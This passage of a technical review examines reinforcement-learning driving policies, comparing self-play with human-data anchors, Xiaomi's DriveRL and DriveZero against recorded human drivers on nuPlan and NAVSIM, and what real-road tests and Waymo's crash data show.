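| Clone | 14.1 | 14.4 | 44 |
| Self-play | 8.9 | 27.3 | 67 |
| Self-play with anchor | 6.4 | 14.7 | 76 |

Without the anchor, collisions tripled when recorded drivers replaced the copies. That is expected of a policy that relies on its own conventions, although its haste probably contributed. Much of the effect doesn't show in the averages because more than 70 percent of the recorded paths don't cross anybody else's. In the training scenes, cars without the anchor collided 40 to 65 percent of the time when their path crossed at least one other, while the anchored policy's rate stayed within about 8 percentage points of its rate among copies.

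The anchored policy still drove poorly. On unseen scenes it collided with recorded drivers as often as the clone did, though it reached many more goals. Cornelisse and Vinitsky's simulator ran at about 2,000 steps per second, so five days of training provided only 140 million steps, and the policies were still improving when training stopped.

### A larger anchor

*SPACeR* replaces the small clone with a version of SMART, an imitation model trained on the full Waymo dataset. SMART predicts each road user's next movement from a fixed list of short movements, much as Waymo's planning networks do. When used as an anchor, SMART receives the whole scene, while the policy receives only its surroundings. Training also rewards the policy for each action to which SMART assigns a high probability.

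*SPACeR* computes the KL divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \tau)$, which changes what the penalty discourages. The table compares the two directions for a choice between two actions.

| Behaviour | $D_{\text{KL}}(\tau \,\Vert\, \pi_\theta)$ | $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \tau)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor waits 50% of the time, policy waits 99% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
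| Anchor swerves 0.1% of the time, policy swerves 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

Human-regularised PPO mainly penalises a policy for giving up something people often do, while *SPACeR* mainly penalises it for doing something people rarely do. The *SPACeR* penalty therefore lets a policy settle on one of several human habits, but discourages an unusual emergency manoeuvre more strongly.

*SPACeR* mainly measures realism, as defined by Waymo's contest for simulated traffic. The test runs each scene 32 times and estimates how likely the recorded human's behaviour would be among the simulated drives. It does this for features such as speed, acceleration, distance to other objects and departures from the road, then combines the results into a score between 0 and 1. Plain self-play scored 0.710, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and *SPACeR* 0.741. SMART scored 0.720 after ordinary training and 0.766 after closed-loop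 fine-tuning.

Most of the gain came from the KL penalty. In a separate comparison, self-play with only the task reward scored 0.70 for realism. Adding the reward for likely actions gave 0.69, while adding the KL penalty gave 0.73. Rewarding likelihood alone pushes a policy towards the most common action, so it loses the variety of human driving. With the KL penalty in place, removing the goal reward raised realism slightly, to 0.74. Without a goal reward, the cars no longer have that incentive to hurry.

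The anchor did not have to be especially good. The trained policy reached 0.73 even when its anchor was a small version of SMART that scored only 0.64. But in the main experiments, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded movements during training. As Cornelisse and colleagues observe, this makes it hard to tell how much the policy learned from the anchor and how much from the recorded people.

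### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues removed that uncertainty by letting the policy control every road user during training. They used the sparse +1/−1 reward from the example of the double-parked van. They cloned anchors from amounts of human driving ranging from 10 minutes to 30 hours, and set $\lambda$ to 0.075. The self-play policy then trained from scratch for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The policy received more than 140 times as much training as human-regularised PPO had.

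They tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes in which the other road users repeated their recorded movements. A clean arrival means reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. All figures are percentages.

| Policy | Human driving cloned | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
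| With anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| With anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| With anchor | 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| With anchor | 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5 | 17.9 | 16.8 | 37.9 |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Thirty minutes of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and further data made little difference to them. The anchor itself drove badly, arriving cleanly in only 37 percent of scenes. These results support the idea that human data mainly needs to favor one way of driving over others, while the reward and a great deal of practice provide the skill.

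The anchored policy was worse than plain self-play in some respects. It left the road about twice as often, so with 30 minutes of data the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. Collisions counted as the fault of others under the scoring rule also rose, from about 0.6 to 1.3 percent of scenes, probably because the anchored car drives more slowly and a replayed car behind it cannot brake in response.

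SMART's low rate of clean arrivals is an unfair measure of its driving, because the model receives the road layout and past movements but no destination. At-fault collisions are a fairer comparison, and on that measure the anchored policy did better with 30 minutes of human driving data than SMART did with 2,500 times as much.

Human data reduced the severity of collisions even more than their number. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact would change the car's speed, a common predictor of injury. For two equally heavy cars, their formula gives 55 percent of the closing speed. The risk of serious injury rises substantially when the change exceeds 15 mph. Human data cut the share of at-fault collisions above that threshold from 23 percent to 2 percent. Since there were also fewer collisions, the number this severe fell from about 50 to about one in 10,000 scenes. The largest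 change in speed fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The estimates rely on masses guessed from vehicle size, but errors in those masses could hardly explain such a large difference.

Slower driving probably explains much of this improvement. The average distance from the human's position fell from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the route and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. In the videos, the anchored cars also kept longer gaps, cut in less and yielded at junctions. The study did not include a policy that was merely slower, so it can't separate the benefit of patience from that of following human conventions.

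### How much human data is really involved

The 30 minutes cover only the driving that the anchor imitates. Self-play also used the roads, starting positions and goals from up to 50,000 recorded nine-second scenes, or 125 hours of traffic. From these scenes, the policy learned where people drive and where they want to go, but not how they got from start to goal.

With the same 30-minute anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14 percent with 10 practice scenes and 0.7 percent with 50,000. Starting positions and goals for these scenes are easier to collect than good demonstrations, and a program may be able to generate many of them, as Wang and colleagues did for Singapore.

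Cornelisse and colleagues also selected the test scenes that need the most coordination, the 200 in which the car's recorded path crossed others most often. The at-fault collision rate there was 4.9 percent without human data and 2.1 to 2.8 percent with at least 30 minutes of it. SMART, trained by imitation on 52 days of driving, had a rate of 2.7 percent. This was practically the same as the 2.6 percent for the 30-minute anchor, whose training also included 63 years of practice. These figures don't support the study's description of the lead over SMART as unchanged.

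Cornelisse and colleagues think the practice scenes are partly to blame, because they are short and seldom bring cars into conflict. They suggest practising more on scenes that are difficult for the policy, and sometimes letting the anchor drive the other cars.

When IDM cars replaced the recorded drivers in the same 200 scenes, human data helped less clearly. The at-fault rate was 3.8 percent without it, 2.8 percent with 30 minutes and 3.6 percent with three hours. IDM cars have no human habits to anticipate, so these results suggest that the trained car learns something specific to human traffic from the anchor, and that the gain depends on how closely the test traffic resembles the recorded traffic.

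### Whether cars should drive like people

SMART was the most realistic policy in the 2026 study, scoring 0.755, compared with 0.725 for self-play with an anchor and 0.680 for self-play without one. But it had more than twice as many at-fault collisions as the anchored policy on ordinary scenes. Driving more like a person therefore doesn't guarantee driving more safely, and a designer has to decide why the car should resemble a person at all.

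In a traffic simulation, the goal is realism, so simulated drivers should follow too closely and brake late as often as real ones do. For the self-driving car itself, driving like a human is useful mostly because it helps other drivers predict which side the car will take and whether it will wait. Copying human inattention doesn't help them.

The realism score doesn't separate these parts of human driving. *SPACeR* describes a scene in which the recorded driver turned into a car park and the policy continued straight along the road. The policy's choice was perfectly good, but it received a low score. When sensor errors make a recorded car appear to collide or leave the road, a policy that repeats the error scores higher. A longer following distance can also lower the score, although it makes the car easier to share a road with.

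Some differences from human driving are risky even when they look like improvements. A car that brakes later than any person could, because it reacts faster, may alarm its passengers and the pedestrian in front of it. A car that stops abruptly where people would roll through may get hit from behind. These are reasons to keep training a policy to drive somewhat like people even after it has become very good at avoiding collisions.

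Developers must also choose which drivers the anchor should represent. Wang and colleagues found that self-play on a new city's map made a policy more realistic there, but they say that local driving culture is hard to capture from a map. A policy anchored to Boston drivers may therefore still drive like them in Singapore. Half an hour of local driving data might correct this, but Wang and colleagues did not test so small an amount.

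### Traffic that stands in for people

None of these self-play studies put the policy on a road with human drivers. Replayed drivers cannot respond to the car, and IDM cars have few human habits.

A very low collision rate in replay may mean that a policy has learned to drive around people who ignore it. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies among replayed drivers instead of in self-play. These policies had at-fault collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 percent of the replay scenes, lower than for any anchored self-play policy. When they drove among copies of themselves, which do respond, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. *TreeIRL* (2025), which tests a planner in replayed traffic, similarly treats collisions from behind more as a sign of how far the car has fallen behind the recorded human than as a measure of safety.

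*SPACeR* proposes using its policies as more responsive traffic for testing other planners. Across 38 planners, scores in this traffic agreed less with replay scores than scores in SMART's traffic did. *SPACeR* interprets the lower agreement as evidence of more realistic reactions, but a worse model of human drivers could also produce it. Only a comparison with real people could show which explanation is right.

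People may also treat a self-driving car differently from other cars. In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He compared 264 recordings of people following a Waymo car with 1,376 of people following an ordinary one. The more aggressive drivers left an average gap of 2.2 seconds behind the Waymo car and 2.0 seconds behind other cars. Inverse reinforcement learning also inferred different preferences for the two cases. But Cornelisse and colleagues, who use some of the same data, say people were driving the Waymo cars by hand. If so, the difference may come from the cars' conspicuous sensors or the careful style of Waymo's drivers.

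Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggest having people drive alongside the policy in virtual reality. Researchers could then see whether a person hesitates, brakes or misjudges what the car will do, without putting anyone at risk.

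## Whether reinforcement learning beats the recorded human driver in simulation

Researchers who report that a policy drives better than people usually compare it with a recording of a human driver. They move the tested car exactly as the human drove it and score the result with the same program that scores the policy. Xiaomi published the strongest result of this kind in September 2026. Its policy DriveRL, which receives privileged state, outscored the recorded drivers in all six of its tests on nuPlan. DriveZero, a camera-only policy that learned from DriveRL, scored 95.3 on NAVSIM, against 94.8 for the human drivers. DriveRL's lead is fairly convincing, but DriveZero's reflects the scoring formula more than the quality of its driving.

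### Training DriveRL

Xiaomi trained DriveRL, DriveZero's 5.7-million-parameter teacher model, with PPO from random weights. Each training drive started from one of 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes and lasted up to 22 seconds. Half of the scenes used replayed traffic and half used cars controlled by IDM. With 196,608 parallel simulations on 96 GPUs, the policy completed about 330 years of simulated driving in 21 hours. The recordings supplied the starting positions, traffic and goals, but the policy received no reward for matching the human's driving.

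When traffic is replayed, a car that enters the recording after ten seconds may appear on top of the policy's car, because the policy's car is no longer where the human's was. The simulator therefore adds cars that enter late only while the policy's car is within 5 metres of the human's position. It also makes a few of the vehicles ahead brake hard at random, because recorded drivers seldom do.

*DriveZero* gives the reward at each step as

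$$r_t = h_t + (1-d_t)\Big(g_t + \frac{1}{110}\prod_{k=1}^{6} q_{t,k}\Big)$$

The term $h_t$ is the penalty for a serious failure. It is −1 for a collision; for leaving the road, it starts from −2 and depends on speed. Either failure ends the drive and sets $d_t$ to 1, which cancels the rest of the reward for that step. Reaching the goal earns a one-time reward $g_t$ of 0.5. The six soft scores $q_{t,k}$ lie between 0 and 1 and cover crossing lane lines, distance from the lane centre, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. A drive has 110 steps, so a perfect drive earns a total of 1 from the soft scores.

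Multiplying the soft scores stops the policy from making up for one fault with high scores elsewhere. If comfort is 0.2 and the other five scores are perfect, the step receives 20 percent of the full reward, whereas averaging the six scores would give 87 percent.

This reward passes the check that most of the rewards evaluated by Knox and colleagues failed. Leaving out discounting, a car that parks in its lane with perfect soft scores earns 1, a car that crashes halfway earns at most −0.5, and a car that reaches its goal earns up to 1.5. Driving therefore earns more on average than parking only if at least three trips in four succeed. That threshold is still far too lenient for a real road, but it is much stricter than under CaRL's reward for nuPlan, where a success rate of a little over one in five was enough.

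### Searching before acting

After training, DriveRL can simply carry out its most probable action. Xiaomi also tested a version with test-time search, which spends extra computation on each decision without changing the network's weights. The policy samples up to 63 alternative first actions. A small simulation then runs each one forward for five steps, about a second, with the policy choosing the later actions and the other road users continuing roughly as they were moving. If no serious failure occurs, the score of a candidate is

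$$S = \sum_{\ell=0}^{4}\gamma^{\ell} r_\ell + \gamma^{5}\, V(o_5)$$

where $V(o_5)$ is the critic's estimate of the return from the situation at the end of that second. The search replaces the usual action only if an alternative scores at least 0.03 higher. If braking behind the double-parked van scores 0.80, an alternative with 0.82 changes nothing, while one with 0.84 takes over. The margin is there because both the forecast and the critic are approximate.

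The search raised the average score across the six nuPlan tests from 93.01 to 93.57 with 64 candidates, but only to 93.12 with eight. Its largest gains came in replayed traffic.

### A recording cannot brake

The six tests use three sets of 15-second nuPlan scenes, each run once with replayed traffic (non-reactive) and once with IDM cars (reactive).

| Scenes | Traffic | Recorded human | DriveRL | DriveRL with search |
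|---|---|---|---|---|
| Val14 (1,118) | Replayed | 93.53 | 95.16 | 95.54 |
| Val14 | IDM | 80.32 | 94.25 | 94.53 |
| Test14-hard (272) | Replayed | 85.96 | 89.97 | 91.13 |
| Test14-hard | IDM | 68.80 | 89.18 | 89.15 |
| Test14-random (261) | Replayed | 94.03 | 94.50 | 95.93 |
| Test14-random | IDM | 75.86 | 95.00 | 95.12 |

DriveRL leads the recorded human drivers by 14 to 20 points in IDM traffic, but that lead is nearly meaningless because, as in the 2023 comparison of planners, the recorded drivers were responding to the original traffic rather than to the IDM cars. For example, if a driver pulled away from a light close behind a car that accelerated quickly, the IDM car that replaces it may accelerate more slowly, and the replayed car then hits it because it can't brake in response. On Val14, the recording loses 13.2 points when IDM cars replace the original traffic, which accounts for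 almost all of DriveRL's 13.9-point lead.

Replayed traffic makes the comparison fairer and even favours the human somewhat, because the other drivers were responding to the human when they were recorded. If the policy reaches a junction two seconds later than the human did, the gap the human used may have closed.

DriveRL still won there, by 1.6 points on Val14, 4.0 on Test14-hard and 0.5 on Test14-random. The scores are averages over scenes, so these leads are equivalent to turning about 18, 11 and 1 complete failures into perfect drives. The one-scene lead on Test14-random could easily be luck, but with search it grows to about five scenes. Gigaflow and CaRL scored slightly lower than DriveRL wherever their results overlap.

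DriveRL's advantage over the recorded human must come from checks other than progress. nuPlan measures progress against the distance the human covered, so the human can lose almost no points on that check, while DriveRL scored 96.3, 91.7 and 95.5 on it in replayed traffic. Xiaomi does not report where the human lost points. Some of the losses may come from errors in the labels, and others could come from ordinary habits such as driving slightly over the speed limit. nuPlan weights speed-limit compliance almost as heavily as time to collision.

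The human also gets no credit for stopping at red lights, because neither nuPlan's score nor DriveRL's reward includes them. In a separate experiment with a third as many processors, Xiaomi added a red-light term to the reward. Violations in scenes where the human had obeyed the light fell from 3.9 to 2.0 percent, but all six nuPlan scores also fell, by 1.2 to 3.1 points. These losses can't simply be subtracted from DriveRL's scores, since the training differed. But they are about as large as its lead over the recorded drivers in replayed traffic, so part of that lead may depend on the benchmark leaving out a law that the drivers obeyed.

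### From exact positions to cameras

Each frame in a driving log pairs camera images with the exact positions of everything nearby. Xiaomi used these pairs to train DriveZero, a policy that observes its surroundings only through cameras, to imitate DriveRL, a process known as distillation. For each frame, DriveRL, with its weights frozen, receives the positions and a goal and drives for four seconds among replayed traffic. DriveZero receives images from four cameras, the car's own motion and a navigation command, and proposes 64 paths. Training moves the closest of the 64 towards DriveRL's path, the same way DrivoR learns from a human driver's path.

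Like DrivoR, DriveZero then follows the proposal with the best predicted PDMS. The camera policy never drives in a simulator during training. It learns by imitating a driver that learned by trial and error.

To test how much the teacher's paths to additional goals matter, Xiaomi trained three versions of DriveZero with a smaller vision network. The last row gives the recorded drivers' results for comparison.

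| Source of the training paths | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 92.0 | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| DriveRL, same goals | 91.6 | 95.3 | 93.6 |
| DriveRL, additional goals | 91.8 | 96.3 | 94.4 |
| *Recorded drivers* | 87.5 | 100 | 94.8 |

With the same goals, the reward-trained teacher's paths were slightly worse training examples than human paths. The teacher's advantage came from the additional goals. This is a good argument for a teacher that can provide paths to new goals, but it isn't evidence that the teacher drives better than people on the routes they took.

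The version trained on human paths scored 4.5 points higher for progress than the humans it imitated, although it had no reward-trained teacher. As with DrivoR, the likely cause is the scoring network, which all three versions share.

DriveZero itself uses a larger vision network and scored 94.8, level with the human driver. Xiaomi then added 237,000 synthetic scenes from SimScale, which *Learning to Drive via Real-World Simulation at Scale* (2026) introduced to generate realistic scenes with reactive traffic. The resulting model, DriveZero-Scale, scored 95.3.

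### Recomputing the human's 94.8

The recorded drivers score 100 for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision, 99.9 for comfort and 87.5 for progress. Averages of PDMS components normally can't be combined after the fact, but the human passes both gates in every scene, so here the weighted average gives the exact total:

$$\frac{5 \times 87.5 + 5 \times 100 + 2 \times 99.9}{12} = 94.8$$

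The human loses 5.2 points, of which 0.02 are for comfort and the rest for progress. A policy can therefore beat the human by more than 0.02 points only by getting further along the route.

The human driver's perfect safety scores result partly from how the benchmark's designers chose the scenes. *NAVSIM* removed every scene in which the human's own path scored below 0.8, partly to filter out faulty labels. A collision, a departure from the road or a near miss always keeps the score below 0.8, so the filter removed every scene in which the human failed one of these checks. Before filtering, the human average was 91. *NAVSIM* did not filter scenes by the policy's score, so the benchmark favours the human on safety.

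The progress score, however, penalizes the human driver for covering less distance than PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that sets the reference distance. PDM-Closed is given the exact state of the scene and tries 15 combinations of speed and lane position. On the same test, it scores 99.9 for progress but only 94.6 for collisions and 89.9 for time to collision, so it often drives too aggressively.

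The next table shows where DriveZero-Scale does better and worse than the recorded drivers. The effect of the two gates is the difference that remains after accounting for the other terms.

| Component | Human | DriveZero-Scale | Effect on PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 87.5 | 92.5 | +2.08 |
| Time to collision | 100 | 97.3 | −1.13 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0 |
| No at-fault collision | 100 | 99.2 | −0.43, together with the next row |
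| Drivable area | 100 | 99.4 | |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.3 | +0.52 |

If the reference distance is 40 metres, a five-point gain in progress is 2 metres over four seconds, or less than 2 km/h of extra speed. The policy makes this gain but has a near miss in about 330 of the 12,146 test scenes, leaves the road in about 70 and causes a collision in roughly 100.

All the scenes together contain only 13.5 hours of driving. *TerraTransfer++* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate for ordinary driving in the United States at one collision every 16,000 hours. The policy's collision rate can't be compared directly with that figure, because NAVSIM's scenes are harder than average, the policy can't revise its plan for four seconds, and replayed cars never make room for it. Still, the total score clearly doesn't measure safety, since it ranks this policy above a driver with no collisions.

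The ranking also depends on the weights. If the gates lowered the scores by as much as before, raising the weight on time to collision from 5 to a little over 7 would put the human ahead again. *NAVSIM* reported a standard deviation of 0.56 points across training runs of an older planner that differed only in random seed. DriveZero-Scale's lead is about the same size.

DriveRL provides much stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can beat the recorded driver. Given exact positions, it scored 95.8 on the same scenes, with 99.8 for collisions, 99.9 for drivable area, 99.1 for time to collision and 91.5 for progress. The weight on time to collision would have to more than triple before the human scored higher. A policy trained by reward can evidently get further than the recorded drivers while losing very little on these safety scores, provided it knows where everything is. It loses much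 of that safety when it has to work from images.

### What the drivers were trying to do

Karnchanachari and colleagues say that the drivers who recorded nuPlan were told to drive naturally and safely, along known routes between places such as hotels and casinos. Nobody asked them to cover as much ground as possible in the next four seconds. DriveZero-Scale outperforms them on an objective they weren't pursuing, as one should expect from a policy chosen for its score.

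Some of the extra progress may still be better driving. *DriveZero* shows scenes in which the human hesitates or stays stopped although the road ahead looks clear, while the policy sets off smoothly. The human may have been inattentive, but may also have been waiting for a pedestrian to decide whether to cross, or making a full stop at a stop sign, which PDMS does not check. The four-second simulation is too short to show whether waiting was wise, or whether the car that set off earlier just reached the same queue sooner.

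Outscoring the human doesn't require reinforcement learning either. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) made thousands of smooth variants of the recorded path in each scene, going a little further or a little to one side, and scored each with a program. Among the scenes where they found usable alternatives, 55 percent had at least one that outscored the human, and the best alternative scored 4.65 points higher on average. Where the human scored below 95, the points were lost almost entirely on progress. Their planner, DriveSTA, learned from these variants and the original human paths, and a version with added synthetic scenes scored 95.6. Another camera planner, *FPD-Drive* (2026), scored 94.9.

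Xiong and colleagues at Applied Intuition trained a camera policy from a self-play teacher, without human paths. It scored 95.5, which ranks it above DriveZero-Scale on the benchmark. But its time-to-collision score was 92.2, so it had a near miss in about 8 percent of scenes, nearly three times as often as DriveZero-Scale. To reach 95.5 overall, it must have had a progress score of at least 97.

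*SimWAM* (2026) lists the recorded human drivers' scores under NAVSIM's second version. They are again perfect for collisions, drivable area and time to collision, and again lowest for progress, at 87.4.

### Training on the test

DriveZero's scoring network learns to predict the components of PDMS, the same metric used to evaluate its choices. This is legitimate because the training and test scenes are different, and DrivoR does the same. But a high score then partly measures how well a network has learned the scoring rules, which the recorded drivers were never trained on. In DriveSTA, the best of the 64 initial proposals averages about 99.8, so almost all the lost points come from failing to pick that proposal.

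DriveRL's reward matches its test less closely, but it also covers collisions, time to collision, comfort and speeding, which are most of what nuPlan scores.

Xiaomi replies that the driving carries over to tests with other rules and other roads. One such test is navhard, a set of difficult scenes for NAVSIM's second version. In the first stage, the policy plans from real images. In the second, it plans from rendered images that show the same street from a shifted position, as if the car had drifted. DriveZero-Scale scored 57.1 out of 100, the best published result at the time. The synthetic training scenes raised the second-stage score from 60.8 to 69.1 but lowered the first-stage score by 1.8 points.

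PDM-Closed, which uses simple rules and exact positions, scored 56.6 on navhard. DriveRL scored 55.6, lower than both PDM-Closed and the camera policy it was used to train. One reason is that navhard checks whether successive plans agree with each other, and DriveRL's reward included no such check. DriveRL scored only 18 on it in the first stage and 11 in the second.

HUGSIM is a stronger test of transfer, because it runs in closed loop and its streets come from four datasets that Xiaomi did not use to train the planner. DriveZero-Scale scored 46.6 without adjustment to the new simulator, while the version of DrivoR with synthetic scenes scored 38.1. A network that had only learned the quirks of PDMS would be unlikely to gain so much. But DriveSTA, which learned partly from human paths, later scored 46.7, and without synthetic scenes it scored 44.0 to DriveZero's 39.4. So the transfer is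 real, but policies that learn from human demonstrations can achieve it too.

These harder results don't show whether the policies drive better than people, because they include no human score for comparison. DriveZero-Scale completed only 54.5 percent of its HUGSIM routes on average, which would be poor for a person in ordinary traffic, but some of the scenes are unrealistic. Xiong and colleagues found that in HUGSIM's hardest group, vehicles sometimes pass through one another or hit the tested car whatever it does. In their tests, a car that only accelerated straight ahead outscored every policy that reacted to traffic. A careful human driver would wait for an oncoming vehicle, and so would probably score badly there too.

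## What is known from real roads

In 2018, Wayve presented the first real car trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a deep neural network. Published road tests of reinforcement learning are still too short to provide much evidence about crashes. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million miles without a human at the wheel. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning, but it discloses too little about where and how to determine what the method contributes to that record.

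### A safety driver as the source of reward

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) at Wayve trained a two-seat electric car to follow a lane along 250 metres of road. The policy started from random weights and used one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle. The reward was forward speed until the safety driver took over, so the total reward was the distance driven before the intervention. The onboard computer updated the network while the driver put the car back in its lane.

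The car learned the task in 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Is there a better way for autonomous cars to learn to drive?*, an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The team had used a simulator to help choose settings such as the learning rate, but the policy learned to drive on the road itself. But the task was very easy. If another driver wanted to use the road, the team could discard the attempt and restore the earlier weights, so the policy didn't learn from those encounters.

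A program can record that the safety driver took over, but the driver decides when to do it, so an intervention, unlike a collision, is a human judgement. The same driving earns less reward with a nervous safety driver than with a relaxed one. If the driver takes over early, no one can tell whether the car would have recovered. Caution may still help training, since ending attempts conservatively led to a better policy in Wayve's simulator. Kendall and colleagues also note that a car rewarded for distance may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right across traffic in Britain.

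Wayve suggested at the time that a fleet learning from interventions "may be super-human" after a few months. By December 2019, it was describing a system that learned by copying human driving (Wayve, 2019).

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained an unmanned vehicle on campus roads at Tianjin University, among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. They used no reward function. When a human took over, the system stored the human's action and the action the policy would have taken. Training pushed the critic's value for the human's action towards 1 and its value for the policy's action towards −1.

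For driving without interventions, the critic learned from the next step. Leaving out a term that encourages exploration, the rule is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \gamma\, Q(s',a')$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $s'$ and $a'$ are the situation and action that follow. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, an action that leads to a value of −1 one second later gets a value of about −0.90. The policy can thus learn to avoid actions that tend to end in a takeover, including actions the human never corrected.

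Training ran for 100,000 steps and took a little under three hours. Takeovers fell, rose when the team introduced busier traffic at about 50,000 steps, and then fell again. By 80,000 steps the vehicle could complete its route alone, and it later drove a second route it had not trained on. Li and colleagues describe individual drives, so the failure rate over many repetitions is unknown.

The simulator experiments show why a human was needed. PPO had about 45,000 collisions during a million training steps and then completed 44 percent of its test drives. The human-guided method had 32 collisions in 50,000 steps and completed 83 percent. But the human was also showing the policy what to do, much as in DAgger, so the result is weak evidence for learning from outcomes alone.

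### What companies disclose

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) mentions reinforcement learning twice, as one of the techniques that closed-loop simulation makes possible and as a contributor to a separate onboard validation layer. This layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a backstop if the path is unsafe.

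Waymo also has an AI critic that looks for bad driving, both on the road and in simulation. It grades what the car did, including its safety, obedience to traffic law and braking comfort, whereas PPO's critic predicts future reward. These grades could cover much of what simple geometric checks miss, but a learned grader can be wrong. Waymo doesn't say whether the grades serve as a training reward, and it doesn't disclose the reward function, the algorithm or the share of training that uses reinforcement learning.

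The post is less convincing when it says that 200 million miles make it clear that cameras alone aren't enough. Waymo's cars also had radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, so their mileage shows that the combination works, but not how a camera-only fleet would have done.

Xiaomi gives more detail about its method but less evidence from the road. According to *DriveZero*, the company has equipped a small fleet of vehicles with DriveRL, the reward-trained policy that outscored recorded drivers on nuPlan. Xiaomi trained this version on scenes from its own driving logs, with copies of the policy controlling some of the other cars. On the road, the policy receives imperfect inputs from separate systems that detect objects, map the lanes and supply the route. The vehicles run this teacher policy rather than the camera-only planner that learned from it.

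Xiaomi demonstrated the system on one crowded urban road and published a video, but no mileage, intervention rate or crash rate. The video is evidence that a policy trained without human demonstrations can handle real traffic at least some of the time.

World Engine, a research project presented by OpenDriveLab, first trains a driving policy by imitation. It finds rare dangerous events in driving logs, generates harder variants of them and uses reinforcement learning to improve the policy. A researcher's newsletter, kashyap7x, reports 200 kilometres of real driving with the improved policy. That distance is enough to expose gross failures but provides almost no evidence about the crash rate, since most human drivers would cover it without crashing.

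Statements about Wayve and Tesla mainly describe how their systems are built. Claims Journal reports that both companies use end-to-end learning, and that Tesla's only sensors are cameras while Wayve's system can use several kinds of sensor. Developers can train an end-to-end network by imitation, by reward or by both, so the term isn't enough to tell which method a company uses.

Wayve says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first. This suggests the system can handle unfamiliar streets, but the number of cities doesn't show how often a safety driver had to step in. Nissan plans to use the system in Japan, though its technology chief says it is "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions". Wayve also generates artificial driving scenes with its GAIA-2 model, which Autonomous Vehicle International describes as a source of tests and training material.

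NVIDIA acknowledges that most driving models that reason in text are trained by comparing their outputs with recordings, which leaves a gap between training and deployment. It built AlpaGym, a framework for closed-loop reinforcement learning, to narrow that gap. NVIDIA has disclosed how the training works, but the training takes place in simulation, so the disclosure doesn't show how the models perform on real roads.

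### Where the simulator differs from the road

A policy trained on exact positions has to work with estimated ones in a real car. Suppose the perception system places a parked car 20 cm too far forward in one image and corrects the error a tenth of a second later. If the system estimates speed from those two positions alone, the parked car appears to be moving backwards at 2 metres per second. A policy trained only on exact positions may brake for it.

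Xiaomi trained the policy mostly on automatically generated labels, but mixed in the outputs that its cars' perception systems had produced at the time, so the training data included real perception errors. This is more convincing than adding random noise, because real errors often last for several frames or affect a whole group of objects. The method still covers only errors that appeared in the logs.

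Occlusion is harder because a hidden pedestrian may leave no trace in the sensor data. Labels made afterwards from a whole recording can include a person who was behind a van at the time, so a policy trained on them sees people the car could not have seen, as Gigaflow's policy does. The car's own recorded outputs are less likely to include them. Large fleets often face this problem, and Waymo says its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars.

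For policies that work from images, the simulator also has to show what the cameras would see after the car leaves its recorded path. NVIDIA has developed OmniDreams, a model that generates realistic sensor data in response to the policy's actions. Such a model can produce situations that no car has recorded. But if it renders a pedestrian too clearly, or makes one vanish between frames, the policy learns from unrealistic images.

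A real car can also behave differently from the simulated one. DriveRL's simulator uses a kinematic bicycle model, which calculates the car's path from its speed and steering angle as if the tyres never slipped. From 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 12 metres. On a slippery road that allows only half as much braking, it needs 24 metres, so a policy trained with the shorter distance brakes too late.

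The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which varies properties of the simulated world from one drive to the next so that the policy can't rely on exact values. Xiaomi used it extensively. Having to drive well across the whole range usually makes the policy more robust, but it can also make it more cautious than it needs to be for any one car.

The last difference matters most for self-play. Xiaomi used self-play to train the road version because replayed and rule-based cars don't respond as real drivers do. Self-play had helped little on nuPlan, which Xiaomi attributes to the benchmark's use of IDM cars. That explanation is plausible, but Xiaomi didn't report a road test of the same policy trained without self-play. Copies of a policy may respond more naturally than IDM cars but still not respond like people.

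### Waymo's crash record

The simulated checks are all meant to predict crashes on real roads. Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The table compares its crashes per million miles with a benchmark for human drivers.

| Outcome of the crash | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
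| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | −82% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | −95% |

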